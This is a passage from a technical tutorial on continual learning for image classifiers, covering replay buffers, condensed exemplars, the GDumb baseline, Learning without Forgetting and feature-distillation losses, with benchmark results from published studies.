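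REMIND then learned from a stream of images in a single pass, training on each new image together with 50 replayed ones. Hayes and colleagues scored each method by dividing its accuracy by that of a jointly trained network. REMIND scored 0.855, while the best of three methods that combined raw-image replay with distillation scored 0.614. Joint training with the same frozen layers scored 0.929, so freezing accounts for about half of REMIND's shortfall. Storing uncompressed features took 16 times the memory and raised REMIND's score only to 0.868.

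The single pass put the raw-image methods at a disadvantage, because they were designed to go over each stage's data many times. When they did, the best of them beat REMIND by 1.9 points. One of them, BiC, needed 65 hours of training, whereas REMIND took under 12. The test also favoured freezing, since the first 100 classes came from the same collection as the rest. If later images looked very different, the frozen layers might miss details that the new classes depend on. *FETCH* (2024) relies even more on frozen layers. It stores compressed features from a fixed encoder pretrained on other data, and retrains only the classifier on top.

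Condensed exemplars are artificial images made to replace a larger number of real ones. Researchers call the technique dataset distillation, though it doesn't train a network to imitate a teacher. *Distilled Replay* (Rosasco, Carta and colleagues, 2021) starts with one real image per class. It trains a freshly initialised network on these images for a few steps, measures the network's loss on real data after each step, and adjusts the pixels to lower the total loss. It repeats this with many different initial networks so that the images don't suit only one of them.

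With one exemplar per class and a single pass through the data, using condensed images instead of random real ones raised final accuracy on MNIST, learned in five stages, from 61% to 82%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose only from 19% to 24%, and even a network that kept all past data reached 35%. One image can summarise a simple digit but not photographs of dogs, which vary too much.

Condensed images also lose their advantage as the buffer grows, because each additional one contributes less than another real image would. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a mixture in *Hybrid Memory Replay*. They made ten condensed images per class, then chose ten real ones to complement them. The table gives average incremental accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100, with 20 exemplars per class in every case. FOSTER is a stronger replay method than iCaRL.

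| Method | Stages | All real | All condensed | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 5 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| iCaRL | 10 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| FOSTER | 5 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 78.8 |
| FOSTER | 10 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 76.0 |

The mixture helped both methods, but condensed images alone made FOSTER slightly worse. Even for iCaRL trained in ten stages, using them alone lowered final accuracy from 44.4% to 43.7%. Making the images also takes a lot of computing. Kong and colleagues ran 10,000 optimisation steps.

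*Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation* (2026) returns to very small buffers. Its method, ProtoCore, adjusts an artificial image until its features match the class's average feature vector, or prototype. It then replays several altered versions of that image. The results labelled task-incremental give two accuracy measures on each of four benchmarks. ProtoCore with one condensed image per class beat iCaRL with 20 real images in five of these eight comparisons. On CIFAR-100 in ten stages, ProtoCore scored 86.1 to iCaRL's 71.5 on one measure and 39.5 to 43.4 on the other.

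However, PBCS, which carefully selects 20 real images per class, beat the single condensed image per class in all eight comparisons. With five condensed images per class, the lower of ProtoCore's CIFAR-100 scores rose from 39.5 to 51.1, close to PBCS's 53.4. Condensation now looks useful when there is room for only a few images per class, but real images are simpler and probably better when there is room for hundreds.

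### Mixing old and new data

At the last of ten CIFAR-100 stages, a buffer of 2,000 images holds about 22 for each of the 90 old classes, while each of the ten new classes has 500. The old classes are 90% of the total but have only 29% of the images. This imbalance brings back recency bias, because cross-entropy training teaches a network how common each class is as well as what it looks like. If an image looks equally like an old class and a new one, the network learns to give the new one a probability of 500/522, or 96%, which makes its logit about 3.1 higher than the old one's.

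The trainer can change the proportions when drawing batches. The table compares three ways of doing so at this stage.

| How the trainer draws each batch | Share of old images | Images of each new class per image of each old class | Uses of each exemplar per pass over the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| From all images together | 29% | 22.5 | 1 |
| Half from the buffer, half from the new data | 50% | 9 | 2.5 |
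| Equally from every class | 90% | 1 | 22.5 |

The popular half-and-half rule still leaves each new class nine times as common as each old one. Drawing equally from every class removes the imbalance, but one pass over the 5,000 new images then takes 50,000 training examples in total, and the network trains on the same few old images repeatedly.

Weighting the loss has a similar effect without the extra examples. If batches are half old and half new, and all stages have the same number of classes, the loss at stage *i* can be

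$$L = \frac{1}{i} L_{\text{new}} + \frac{i-1}{i} L_{\text{old}}$$

At the tenth stage, the new data get a weight of 0.1 and the old data 0.9, so every class counts for 1% of the total. Giving rare classes large weights instead of sampling them more often makes the gradient noisier from batch to batch.

Krawczyk and Gepperth, in *An analysis of best-practice strategies for replay and rehearsal in continual learning* (2024), tested these choices on five datasets with stages of equal and unequal sizes. Weighting the loss helped replay from a buffer of 50 exemplars per class, especially over many stages. They tried class-balanced batches only for replay from a generator, a network that produces imitations of old data. Balancing worked best there, but the amount of replay, and therefore the running time, grew with the number of old classes.

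A trainer can also leave the imbalance in place during the main training and correct its effects afterwards. Hayes and colleagues describe two methods from 2018 and 2019 that extend iCaRL in this way. End-to-End Incremental Learning adds a balanced fine-tuning phase, which briefly trains the network on equal numbers of images from old and new classes. In the CIFAR-100 example, this means about 22 images for each of the 100 classes. The phase takes little compute, but it leaves out most of the new images and trains the network yet again on the old exemplars.

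BiC (bias correction) adds two parameters to the output layer. It replaces each new class's logit $o$ with $\alpha o + \beta$ and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a small balanced set of images that the network hasn't trained on. If the network's only fault were the head start of 3.1, the correction would be $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -3.1$. Similarly, changing one constant in the distillation experiment with the missing handwritten 3s removed most of the errors. Neither correction can help if the features no longer separate the classes.

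Nearest-prototype classification doesn't use the final layer. To classify an image, iCaRL compares its feature vector with each class's prototype, which is the average feature vector of that class's exemplars, and picks the class with the closest prototype. The number of training images per class has no direct effect on this rule. The trainer recomputes the prototypes from the stored images after each update, so they continue to match the features as these change, unlike the weights of an ordinary final layer. The rule's weakness is that 20 exemplars give only a rough estimate of the class average.

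Published comparisons rank the repairs differently. In the figures that Prabhu and colleagues collected for *GDumb*, BiC scored 63.8% on CIFAR-100 in 20 stages and iCaRL scored 58.8%. In the ten-stage tests by Kong and colleagues, BiC was slightly behind iCaRL on average and 11 points behind at the end, while WA, which rescales the new classes' weights, beat both. *GDumb* also lists two methods that the original researchers had tested with both an ordinary final layer and nearest prototypes. On CIFAR-100, prototypes were 3.4 points better for one method and 0.7 worse for the other. Once the features are trained, a trainer can try several repairs on the same network with little extra computation.

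These repairs matter most for small buffers. With 400 exemplars per class instead of 20, each new CIFAR-100 class has only 1.25 times as many images as an old one. This leaves little bias to correct, which helps explain why plain replay overtook BiC and WA at that size in the 2025 buffer-size study.

### Memorised buffers

A network that trains on the same few images hundreds of times can memorise them. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) studied how this affects performance on the rest of the old data. They trained networks in five stages on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 25 of the 100 classes in Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs. The buffers held 50 to 100 images per stage, and each batch contained ten new and ten old images.

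On Mini-ImageNet, over 100 runs, the loss on the stored images (the buffer) was almost zero after the later stages, while the loss on test images from the first stage had risen. In Verwimp and colleagues' explanation, replay keeps the network's weights inside the region where the loss on the buffer is low, but training on new data pulls them towards the edge of that region. The buffer's loss is a good guide to the loss on all the old data near the weights' starting point, but a poor one near the edge, where the true loss can already be high.

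If this explanation is right, moving back from the edge should help. They tested this by adding 1 to 20 training steps on the buffer alone after each stage. In this test, the networks made ten passes over each stage's data to encourage memorisation. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, and buffer sizes are totals for all classes.

| Dataset | Buffer | Plain replay | With extra steps on the buffer |
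|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 72.9 | 82.3 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 90.2 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 46.7 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 25.7 | 29.8 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 1,000 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

The extra steps helped most with the smallest buffers, as the explanation predicts, but on CIFAR-10 the gain was no larger than the variation between runs. On every dataset, a larger buffer helped far more than the extra steps did.

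Two years earlier, Chaudhry and colleagues had concluded that repeated training on a tiny buffer improves, rather than harms, accuracy on unseen old data. A single exemplar per class raised average accuracy by 7 to 17 points. They argued that training on the new tasks keeps the network from overfitting the old exemplars. In both studies, replay from a tiny buffer beats no replay but falls well short of training on all the old data. Verwimp and colleagues point out that the 2019 analysis used closely related tasks, the same digits at different rotations, and argue that dissimilar tasks pull the network towards the edge instead.

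Memorisation may also occur with larger buffers. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), an agent learned a sequence of tasks over 900 million frames. Buffers of 450 million and 50 million frames worked about equally well, but a buffer of 5 million led to slightly more forgetting, possibly because the agent trained too often on the same frames.

A network that has memorised the buffer stays near 100% accurate on it but is less accurate on unseen images of the old classes. The trainer has to set these unseen images aside before the network first learns each class, because the network may still remember images it was originally trained on. Two per class would give 180 test images for 90 old classes, enough to estimate overall old-class accuracy to within about seven points. Random cropping and similar alterations make the buffer harder to memorise. In REMIND, removing these alterations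 lowered the score from 0.855 to 0.818.

### Other ways replay fails

A network with recency bias predicts the newest classes too often. On a test set with equal numbers of all 100 classes, the ten newest should receive about 10% of the predictions, so a share of 30% shows bias. The trainer can then lower the new classes' logits by a constant or classify by nearest prototype. If either change restores much of the accuracy on old classes, the features are still good and the problem is in the final layer. If neither does, the features themselves have probably deteriorated, and correcting the output won't be enough.

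Exemplars can also miss part of a class. If 5% of the cat photographs show cats at night, a random sample of 22 cat photographs will include none of them about a third of the time. The network can then forget cats at night while its accuracy on cats as a whole hardly falls. Choosing the images nearest to the class average makes such gaps more likely, because unusual images are the least likely to be near it. A ring buffer keeps the most recent images of each class, which may be nearly identical if they come from a video.

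An uneven stream causes similar trouble for reservoir sampling, which copies the stream's proportions and so keeps few examples of rare classes. *GDumb* includes an MNIST test with overlapping stages and some classes much more common than others. Replay from a reservoir reached 69.1% accuracy, while the class-balancing sampler reached 88.9%. The class-balancing method also retrained its network from scratch, so balancing may account for only part of the difference. To find such failures, a trainer has to measure accuracy separately for each class and, where labels allow, for groups within a class, such as photographs taken by day and by night.

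Too much replay makes the network learn new classes more slowly. At the tenth CIFAR-100 stage, a class-balanced batch of 100 contains only ten new images, so one pass over the new data takes 500 steps instead of 50. Without extra steps, the network trains on each new image a tenth as often as it would without replay. The 2025 buffer-size study found that this loss of plasticity occurred as its buffers grew.

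To check whether replay is hindering learning of the new classes, the trainer can train a second copy of the network on the new data alone for the same number of steps, then test how well each copy tells the new classes apart. Leaving the old classes out of this test matters because the copy trained without replay will label almost everything as new, which would otherwise inflate its score. If the network with replay does much worse, it needs more steps or a smaller share of old images. If more steps don't close the gap, the old and new classes may be competing for the network's capacity.

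Long sequences of small stages are especially difficult for replay. Krawczyk and Gepperth trained a network on 20 classes of handwritten characters, then added ten more one at a time. Replay from a buffer finished at 64%, compared with 89% for joint training. They found that every replay method struggled when the amount of new data shrank from stage to stage.

### Training on the buffer alone

A network with replay learns from every image in the stream but revisits only the few in the buffer. *GDumb* tests whether training on the rest of the stream has any lasting benefit. It fills a buffer with the class-balancing sampler and does no training as the data arrive. When someone needs a prediction, it trains a network from scratch on the buffer alone. If a continual learning method can't beat this with the same buffer, its sequential training hasn't helped.

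Many methods failed the test. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, with two classes per stage and a single pass through the data. MIR replays the stored images whose loss would rise most after the next update.

| Buffer | Plain replay | iCaRL | Replay with MIR | GDumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 27.5 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| 500 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | 41.3 | 32.4 | 47.6 | 61.3 |

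The sequential methods had seen all 50,000 training images, yet a network trained on 1,000 of them did much better. Part of the advantage may come from CutMix, a strong augmentation that pastes part of one image into another. Prabhu and colleagues used it on every dataset except MNIST, where GDumb still beat the best alternative by 91.9% to 87.6%.

The result was different when methods could go over each stage's data many times: sequential training clearly helped. On CIFAR-100 in 20 stages, with a buffer of 2,000, GDumb's average accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 58.8% for iCaRL and 63.8% for BiC. Sequential training also helped in a single-pass test on CIFAR-100 that gave the network the task's identity. With 13 exemplars per class, GDumb reached 60.3%, while the plain replay of Chaudhry and colleagues reached 68.5%.

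GDumb did well again in a test that began with 50 CIFAR-100 classes and added 50 more one at a time. It averaged 58.4%, compared with 47.1% for BiC and 44.2% for iCaRL. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that corrections such as BiC's break down over many small stages. But the buffer can hardly explain GDumb's score. GDumb ended with 2,000 images of 100 classes in both CIFAR-100 tests with many passes, yet its final accuracy in the 20-stage version was only 24.1%. The test that added classes one at a time started from a network already trained on 50 classes, and GDumb may have benefited from that too.

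Verwimp and colleagues later disputed what the check proves. They accept that a new network has an advantage, because it can look for weights that suit all the classes at once, whereas a sequentially trained one has to stay near its first solution. However, they doubt that GDumb counts as continual learning, since the network carries nothing it learns from one stage to the next. This objection doesn't weaken GDumb as a check, because a method that does carry knowledge over should be able to beat one that doesn't.

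*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) introduces RanDumb, which computes fixed random features from raw pixels. These features consistently beat those that deep networks had learned in a single pass over the stream. RanDumb can therefore be used to check whether a method's features were worth learning, alongside GDumb, which tests what the method retains beyond its buffer.

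Both checks take little compute. GDumb needed about a minute on an ordinary graphics card in a test where the fastest continual learning method took four minutes. For a fair comparison, the new network should have the same buffer, architecture and augmentation as the method under test, and train until its accuracy stops improving. The check becomes harder to pass as the buffer grows, because training from scratch on a buffer that holds all the old data is joint training.

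## Label distillation step by step

The best-known method of label distillation is Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which Li and Hoiem (2016) designed for image classifiers whose original training images are no longer available.

### The procedure

Suppose a network recognises the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and has to learn the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a smaller set of everyday photographs. The trainer takes four steps:

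1. Run the old network on the 5,717 VOC training images and record the probabilities it gives to the 1,000 old classes.
2. Add 20 output nodes with random weights. In AlexNet, the network Li and Hoiem mainly used, each node takes in 4,096 features, so this adds about 82,000 weights to some 60 million.
3. Freeze all the old weights and train only the new nodes until they stop improving. Li and Hoiem call this the warm-up.
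4. Unfreeze everything and train all the layers on the new labels and the recorded probabilities together.

The loss for each image in the fourth step is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}, \qquad L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i p'_i \log q'_i$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the VOC labels. In the distillation loss $L_{\text{old}}$, $p'_i$ is the recorded probability of old class *i* and $q'_i$ is the student's current probability, both adjusted for temperature. The number λ sets how much the distillation loss counts. Li and Hoiem also add a small penalty on large weights.

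The recorded probabilities don't have to be correct. If the old network gives a photograph of a sofa a 5% chance of being a park bench, the student learns to keep giving it 5%.

Randomly initialised nodes make large errors at first, and without the warm-up these errors would change the shared layers before the nodes had learned anything useful. The warm-up matters much more for plain fine-tuning than for LwF. When the new task was CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, skipping the warm-up cut ImageNet accuracy from 50.9% to 42.5% for fine-tuning, but only from 54.7% to 53.5% for LwF. Skipping it also raised LwF's accuracy on birds from 57.7% to 59.9%.

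### Temperature

A well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, so the small probabilities barely affect the loss. Li and Hoiem therefore flatten both sets of probabilities with a temperature *T*:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

This is the same as dividing every logit by *T* before the softmax. At *T* = 2, the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 have square roots of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10, which become about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07 after rescaling. The third class has about seven times its original weight.

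Raising the temperature also shrinks the gradients, roughly in proportion to 1/*T*². Hinton and colleagues recommend multiplying the distillation loss by *T*² to compensate. Li and Hoiem's formula has no such factor, so adding it at *T* = 2 makes distillation count four times as much for the same λ. Values of λ from two papers are therefore comparable only if both include the factor or both omit it.

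At very high temperatures, distillation becomes equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits, once each network's logits are shifted to average zero. Hinton and colleagues found that the best temperature depended on the student's size. With at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well, but with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better. A very small student can't match all of the teacher's logits, and a moderate temperature puts less weight on those for the most unlikely classes.

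In continual learning the student is as large as the teacher, so this reason for a moderate temperature mostly disappears. Li and Hoiem chose *T* = 2 by trying several values on held-out data and found that other ways of comparing the outputs worked almost as well. Squared error on the logits is a good alternative with no temperature to tune. Hsu, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation with Features, Logits, and Gradients*, tested it on CIFAR-100 in five stages, with the stage known at test time. It reached 78.3%, compared with 30.5% for fine-tuning and 84.3% for joint training. Matching features reached 70.5% and the best penalty on changes to the weights 64.8%.

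Squared error also works for networks that predict quantities instead of classes and so have no probabilities to flatten. *SLE-FNO* (2026) uses this version of LwF as a baseline.

### Choosing λ

Li and Hoiem set λ to 1 in most of their tests. A larger value generally protects performance on the old task but lowers it on the new one. Very large values sometimes lowered performance on both, perhaps because they act like too high a learning rate for the old task.

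Researchers often choose λ by measuring accuracy on old data, but a trainer who has no old data can't do this. De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, propose a procedure that needs only new data. The trainer first fine-tunes a copy of the network with no defence against forgetting, to find the best achievable accuracy on the new task, and decides how large a drop from this is acceptable. The trainer then trains with distillation at a high λ, and repeats the training with lower values until the drop is small enough.

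Suppose the fine-tuned copy reaches 80% on the new task and the trainer will accept 78%. If λ = 8 gives 70%, λ = 4 gives 75% and λ = 2 gives 78.5%, the trainer stops at 2. This search finds the strongest protection that keeps performance on the new task acceptable, but it takes several training runs and doesn't measure how much the network has forgotten. The best value also varies between fields. *Efficient Rehearsal for Continual Learning in ASR via Singular Value Tuning* (2026), a study of speech recognition, uses λ = 0.1 for LwF because earlier work had found that value to work best.

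### One softmax, several, or none

After several stages, the trainer can compute the old probabilities with one softmax over all old classes or with a separate softmax for each stage. *SS-IL* (Ahn, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) argues for separate ones, because a single softmax can pass on the teacher's recency bias.

Suppose a network learned cats and dogs, then cows and horses, and is now learning sheep. For a picture of a sheep, the teacher produces logits of 1 for cat, 0 for dog, 4 for cow and 3 for horse. At temperature 1, a single softmax gives cat and dog less than 5% of the probability between them, and the student learns to preserve this. Separate softmaxes give 73% to cat and 27% to dog, then 73% to cow and 27% to horse. The student can then raise the cat and dog logits together without changing these probabilities, which could undo the bias. But separate softmaxes also discard the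 information that sheep look more like cows than like cats.

Ahn and colleagues found that their teachers had this bias. When a network that had learned eight groups of ImageNet classes was given images from the ninth, it mostly predicted classes from the eighth. On ImageNet in ten stages, with 20,000 exemplars, distillation averaged 54.7% with a single softmax and 56.8% with separate ones, compared with 53.6% without distillation. When they corrected the bias by balanced fine-tuning, the gap between single and separate softmaxes narrowed to 1.2 points.

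Another option is to treat each old class as a separate yes-or-no question, as Rebuffi and colleagues do in iCaRL. The sigmoid function turns each logit *o* into a score between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-o}}$$

If the teacher's score for an old class is *q*, the distillation loss for that class is

$$-q \log g - (1 - q)\log(1 - g)$$

Unlike a softmax loss, this loss responds to the level of each logit. If training on sheep lowers all four old logits by 5, the differences between them stay the same, so a softmax over the old classes and its distillation loss don't change, even though the network will start to label cats as sheep. A sigmoid score for a logit of 2 would fall from 0.88 to 0.05, and the sigmoid loss would rise sharply. Squared error on the logits also penalises this shift.

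*Adapt Your Teacher* (Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues, 2023) compared the three versions in class-incremental learning without exemplars. The table gives average incremental accuracy in per cent.

| Test | One softmax | One per stage | Per-class sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 equal stages | 42.5 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 equal stages | 31.9 | 34.6 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then 25 stages of 2 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 19.1 |
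| ImageNet-100, 10 equal stages | 54.6 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| ImageNet-100, 20 equal stages | 42.8 | 44.8 | 43.4 |
| ImageNet-100, 50 classes, then 25 stages of 2 | 21.9 | 19.3 | 26.1 |

Separate softmaxes did best with equal stages and worst with stages of two classes. A softmax over two classes preserves only the gap between two logits, which may constrain the network too little. Sigmoids did best in those tests, but Ahn and colleagues replaced iCaRL's sigmoids with softmaxes in both parts of its loss and report much higher accuracy than in the original paper.

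Both softmax versions remain in use, usually at Li and Hoiem's temperature. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) uses one softmax per stage, and *DRDN* (2026) uses a single softmax as part of a larger method, both at *T* = 2.

### The original tests

Li and Hoiem started with networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a set of about 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then added a much smaller task, usually with 5,000 to 6,000 training images. The table shows AlexNet results for four of their seven task pairs, averaged over three runs. Each cell gives the old-task score, then the new-task score. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for VOC, which uses mean average precision.

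| Old task, then new task | Fine-tuning | LwF | Frozen extractor | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then VOC | 55.3 / 75.8 | 56.2 / 76.1 | 57.0 / 75.6 | 56.9 / 75.9 |
| ImageNet, then CUB birds | 50.9 / 57.0 | 54.7 / 57.7 | 57.0 / 52.5 | 55.3 / 56.6 |
| Places365, then CUB birds | 43.3 / 35.8 | 47.9 / 34.8 | 51.7 / 22.5 | 50.2 / 36.3 |
| ImageNet, then MNIST digits | 47.0 / 99.3 | 49.8 / 99.3 | 57.1 / 98.5 | 57.0 / 99.3 |

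When the new task was VOC, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, LwF nearly matched joint training without using any old images. After the network learned to recognise birds, which look little like the scenes in Places365, its accuracy on those scenes fell by 8.4 points with fine-tuning, 3.8 with LwF and 1.5 with joint training. After MNIST, LwF was about 7 points behind joint training on ImageNet, because the network's outputs on handwritten digits contain little of what it learned from photographs.

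The frozen extractor has the same old-task scores as the original network, but the lowest new-task score in every row. It was 12.3 points behind LwF on birds after Places365, even though Li and Hoiem gave it an extra trainable layer of 4,096 nodes. On VOC it was only half a point behind.

LwF also beat fine-tuning on the new task in four of the seven pairs, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Li and Hoiem, who had not expected this, suggest that preserving the old outputs keeps the network from overfitting a small set of new images. Training the shared layers at a tenth of the learning rate didn't work as well as LwF. When the network learned ImageNet and then bird classification, this method scored more than two points lower on both tasks.

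LwF did not match joint training as closely on a larger network, VGG. When VGG learned birds after ImageNet, performance on the old task fell 8.2 points with LwF but only 0.2 with joint training. LwF also did worse than joint training on the old task when Li and Hoiem added new classes in three steps instead of one.

All these tests were task-incremental, with separate output nodes for each task, so the scores do not measure recency bias or confusion between old and new classes.

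### The dispute over old data

Furlanello, Zhao and colleagues independently developed almost the same method, A-LTM, in *Active Long Term Memory Networks* (2016), but came to a different conclusion. Their network first learned to sort photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable into 10 categories and 88 camera viewpoints. It then learned ImageNet while matching the old network's logits, either on the ImageNet images alone or on replayed turntable images as well. The replayed images needed no labels, because the old network supplied the targets.

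| Training on ImageNet | Viewpoint accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3 | 46 |
| Distillation on ImageNet images only | 57 | 40 |
| Distillation with replayed old images | 90 | 41 |
| Joint training | 84 | 45 |

Distillation without old images preserved more than half of the network's ability to recognise viewpoints, but replay preserved nearly all of it. Furlanello and colleagues concluded that new images are enough for distillation only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Otherwise the trainer has to store old images or generate substitutes.

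Li and Hoiem attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of tasks. They started with a large, varied dataset and added a small one, while the A-LTM experiments started with a narrow dataset and added a large one. They consider their order closer to practice, since developers usually start from a well-trained network. They also note that fine-tuning caused far less forgetting in their tests, which they attribute partly to the warm-up, so distillation had less forgetting to prevent.

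The task explanation is plausible, but the warm-up can't account for much of the difference. Removing it lowered LwF's old-task score by at most 1.2 points in Li and Hoiem's own tests, whereas A-LTM without replay ended 33 points behind A-LTM with it. Calling the turntable data "small" is also misleading, because it had about 850,000 images. However, those images lacked variety, and toys on a turntable look little like ImageNet photographs. Li and Hoiem's MNIST result is consistent with this, so the two papers agree, more than their conclusions suggest, that distillation on new images works when those images resemble the old ones.

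### A later defence, and LwF as a baseline

By 2020, researchers mostly cited LwF as a baseline that newer methods could beat, particularly over many stages. Oren and Wolf (2021) argued in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* that these comparisons had used unsuitable networks. They kept *T* = 2 and λ = 1, dropped the warm-up, and changed the network and the training images. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with the stage known at test time.

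| Version | CIFAR-100, 10 stages | Tiny ImageNet, 40 stages |
|---|---|---|
| LwF, AlexNet-style network with dropout | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| LwF, same network without dropout | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| LwF, wide residual network | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| LwF, wide residual network with augmentation | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| Joint training, same network and augmentation | 89.9 | 86.7 |

Dropout switches off random units during training. Oren and Wolf suggest that dropout weakens distillation because the student matches the teacher with a random part of the network at each step, which may not matter for old tasks. Augmentation with random flips, shifts and colour changes widens the range of inputs on which the student matches the teacher. It cut forgetting on CIFAR-100 from 2.9 points to 0.6.

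With these changes, LwF beat every rival that Oren and Wolf tested. The best of them reached 78.2% on CIFAR-100 in ten stages and 67.3% on Tiny ImageNet. However, the comparison left out replay, and the rivals used different networks because they did poorly with the wide one. All the stages also came from the same image collection, which suits LwF best.

LwF remains a standard baseline. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) uses it alongside plain training and replay, and *Low-Complexity Inference in Continual Learning via Compressed Knowledge Transfer* (2025) treats it as one of three standard class-incremental methods. It is also used beyond image classification, as in *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (2026), which includes a version for robots that predict how well they can grip the ground.

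Its results in these comparisons are usually respectable when the network is given the task's identity. In *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026), LwF averaged 70.9% over five sequences of tasks, compared with 80.1% for a separate network per task. Forgetting accounted for about half of the gap, and the rest came from learning the tasks less well initially.

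The results can be far worse when the network must choose among all classes. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) tested a version of LwF strengthened with a replay buffer and two temperatures. With all 100 classes to choose from, the network kept only 1.3% of its initial accuracy on the first task, while replay kept 29.6%. This is surprisingly low for a method with a buffer, and the study was promoting a rival method, so poor tuning may be partly to blame.

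## Feature distillation step by step

Feature distillation compares the teacher and the student before the final layer. For each new image $x$, the trainer runs both networks and takes the feature vector that enters the final layer, $f_{\text{old}}(x)$ from the teacher and $f(x)$ from the student. The simplest loss is the squared distance between them. The trainer multiplies it by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary loss on the new labels:

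$$L_{\text{feat}} = \| f(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x) \|^2$$

The student starts as a copy of the teacher, so this loss is zero at first. When training on the new classes moves a feature, the loss pulls it back with a force of 2λ times the distance it has moved. If the new labels push on a feature with a constant force of 0.4, it settles 0.2 from the teacher's value when λ = 1 and 0.02 from it when λ = 10.

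A trainer can also match activations at earlier layers. Most methods match later ones, where forgetting largely happened in the experiments reported in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (Smith, Tian and colleagues, 2023).

### An exact match amounts to freezing

If λ is so high that the two feature vectors agree exactly on every new image, the final layer receives the same inputs as it would from a frozen extractor, so it cannot classify the new images any better. An exact match can even be worse than freezing, because training enforces it only on new images. The student's weights can still change in ways that preserve the features of cows but alter those of cats.

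In *Elastic Feature Consolidation for Cold Start Exemplar-Free Incremental Learning*, Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2024) found that feature distillation behaved in practice much like freezing the extractor after the first stage. They also showed when this matters. The table gives final accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. PASS uses feature distillation, FeTrIL freezes the extractor, and EFC, their own method, constrains the features less tightly. All three use prototypes, unlike LwF.

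| Method | 50 classes first, the rest in small stages | Ten equal stages |
|---|---|---|
| LwF (label distillation) | 20.7 | 32.8 |
| PASS | 53.4 | 30.5 |
| FeTrIL | 56.8 | 34.9 |
| EFC | 60.9 | 43.6 |

After a first stage of 50 classes, the features are already good enough for most later classes, so keeping them fixed does little harm. But PASS does worse than LwF, despite its prototypes, when the first stage has only ten classes. In *EFC++*, Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2025) measured the cause with linear probes. They trained extractors on 10 to 50 classes, froze them, and tested how well a linear classifier on top could separate all 100 classes. The extractors fell furthest short of a jointly trained one when the first stage had ten classes.

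### Comparing less of each activation

One way to loosen the match is to compare a summary of the activations. The three losses below require storing only the teacher or its activations on the new images, although two of the methods also store exemplars for replay.

LUCIR, which Hou and co-workers introduced in 2019, matches only the direction of the feature vector:

$$L = 1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot f_{\text{old}}(x)}{\|f(x)\| \, \|f_{\text{old}}(x)\|}$$

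The student can change the feature vector's length freely. If the features go from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the squared distance is 25 but this loss is zero. LUCIR's final layer also ignores length, so the change doesn't affect its predictions. The constraint on direction is still strict, and LUCIR also relies on exemplars. In seven tests in *Generative Feature-driven Image Replay for Continual Learning* (Thandiackal, Portenier and colleagues, 2021), LUCIR outperformed iCaRL only once. The two methods also use different classifiers, so the loss may not be the reason.

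PODNet, which Douillard and co-workers introduced in 2020, compares pooled activations at several layers. A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations $a_{c,h,w}$ for each channel $c$, with height $h$ and width $w$. PODNet adds up each row and each column of the grid and compares the totals:

$$L = \sum_{c,h} \Big( \sum_w a_{c,h,w} - \sum_w a^{\text{old}}_{c,h,w} \Big)^2 + \sum_{c,w} \Big( \sum_h a_{c,h,w} - \sum_h a^{\text{old}}_{c,h,w} \Big)^2$$

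The student can rearrange activity within the grid as long as the row and column totals stay the same. If the teacher's grid has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the student's has (0, 2) and (2, 0), every row and column in both grids adds up to 2. The loss is therefore zero, although the squared distance between the grids is 16. PODNet also matches the final feature vector in full, and like LUCIR it uses exemplars.

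Learning without Memorizing, by Dhar and co-workers (2019), stores no exemplars and compares attention maps. An attention map shows which parts of an image support a given class. To compute it, the trainer weights each channel of a late layer by how strongly it raises that class's score, adds the channels together and keeps the positive part. With the map written as a vector $Q$, the loss for a highly ranked old class is

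$$L = \left\| \frac{Q}{\|Q\|} - \frac{Q_{\text{old}}}{\|Q_{\text{old}}\|} \right\|_1$$

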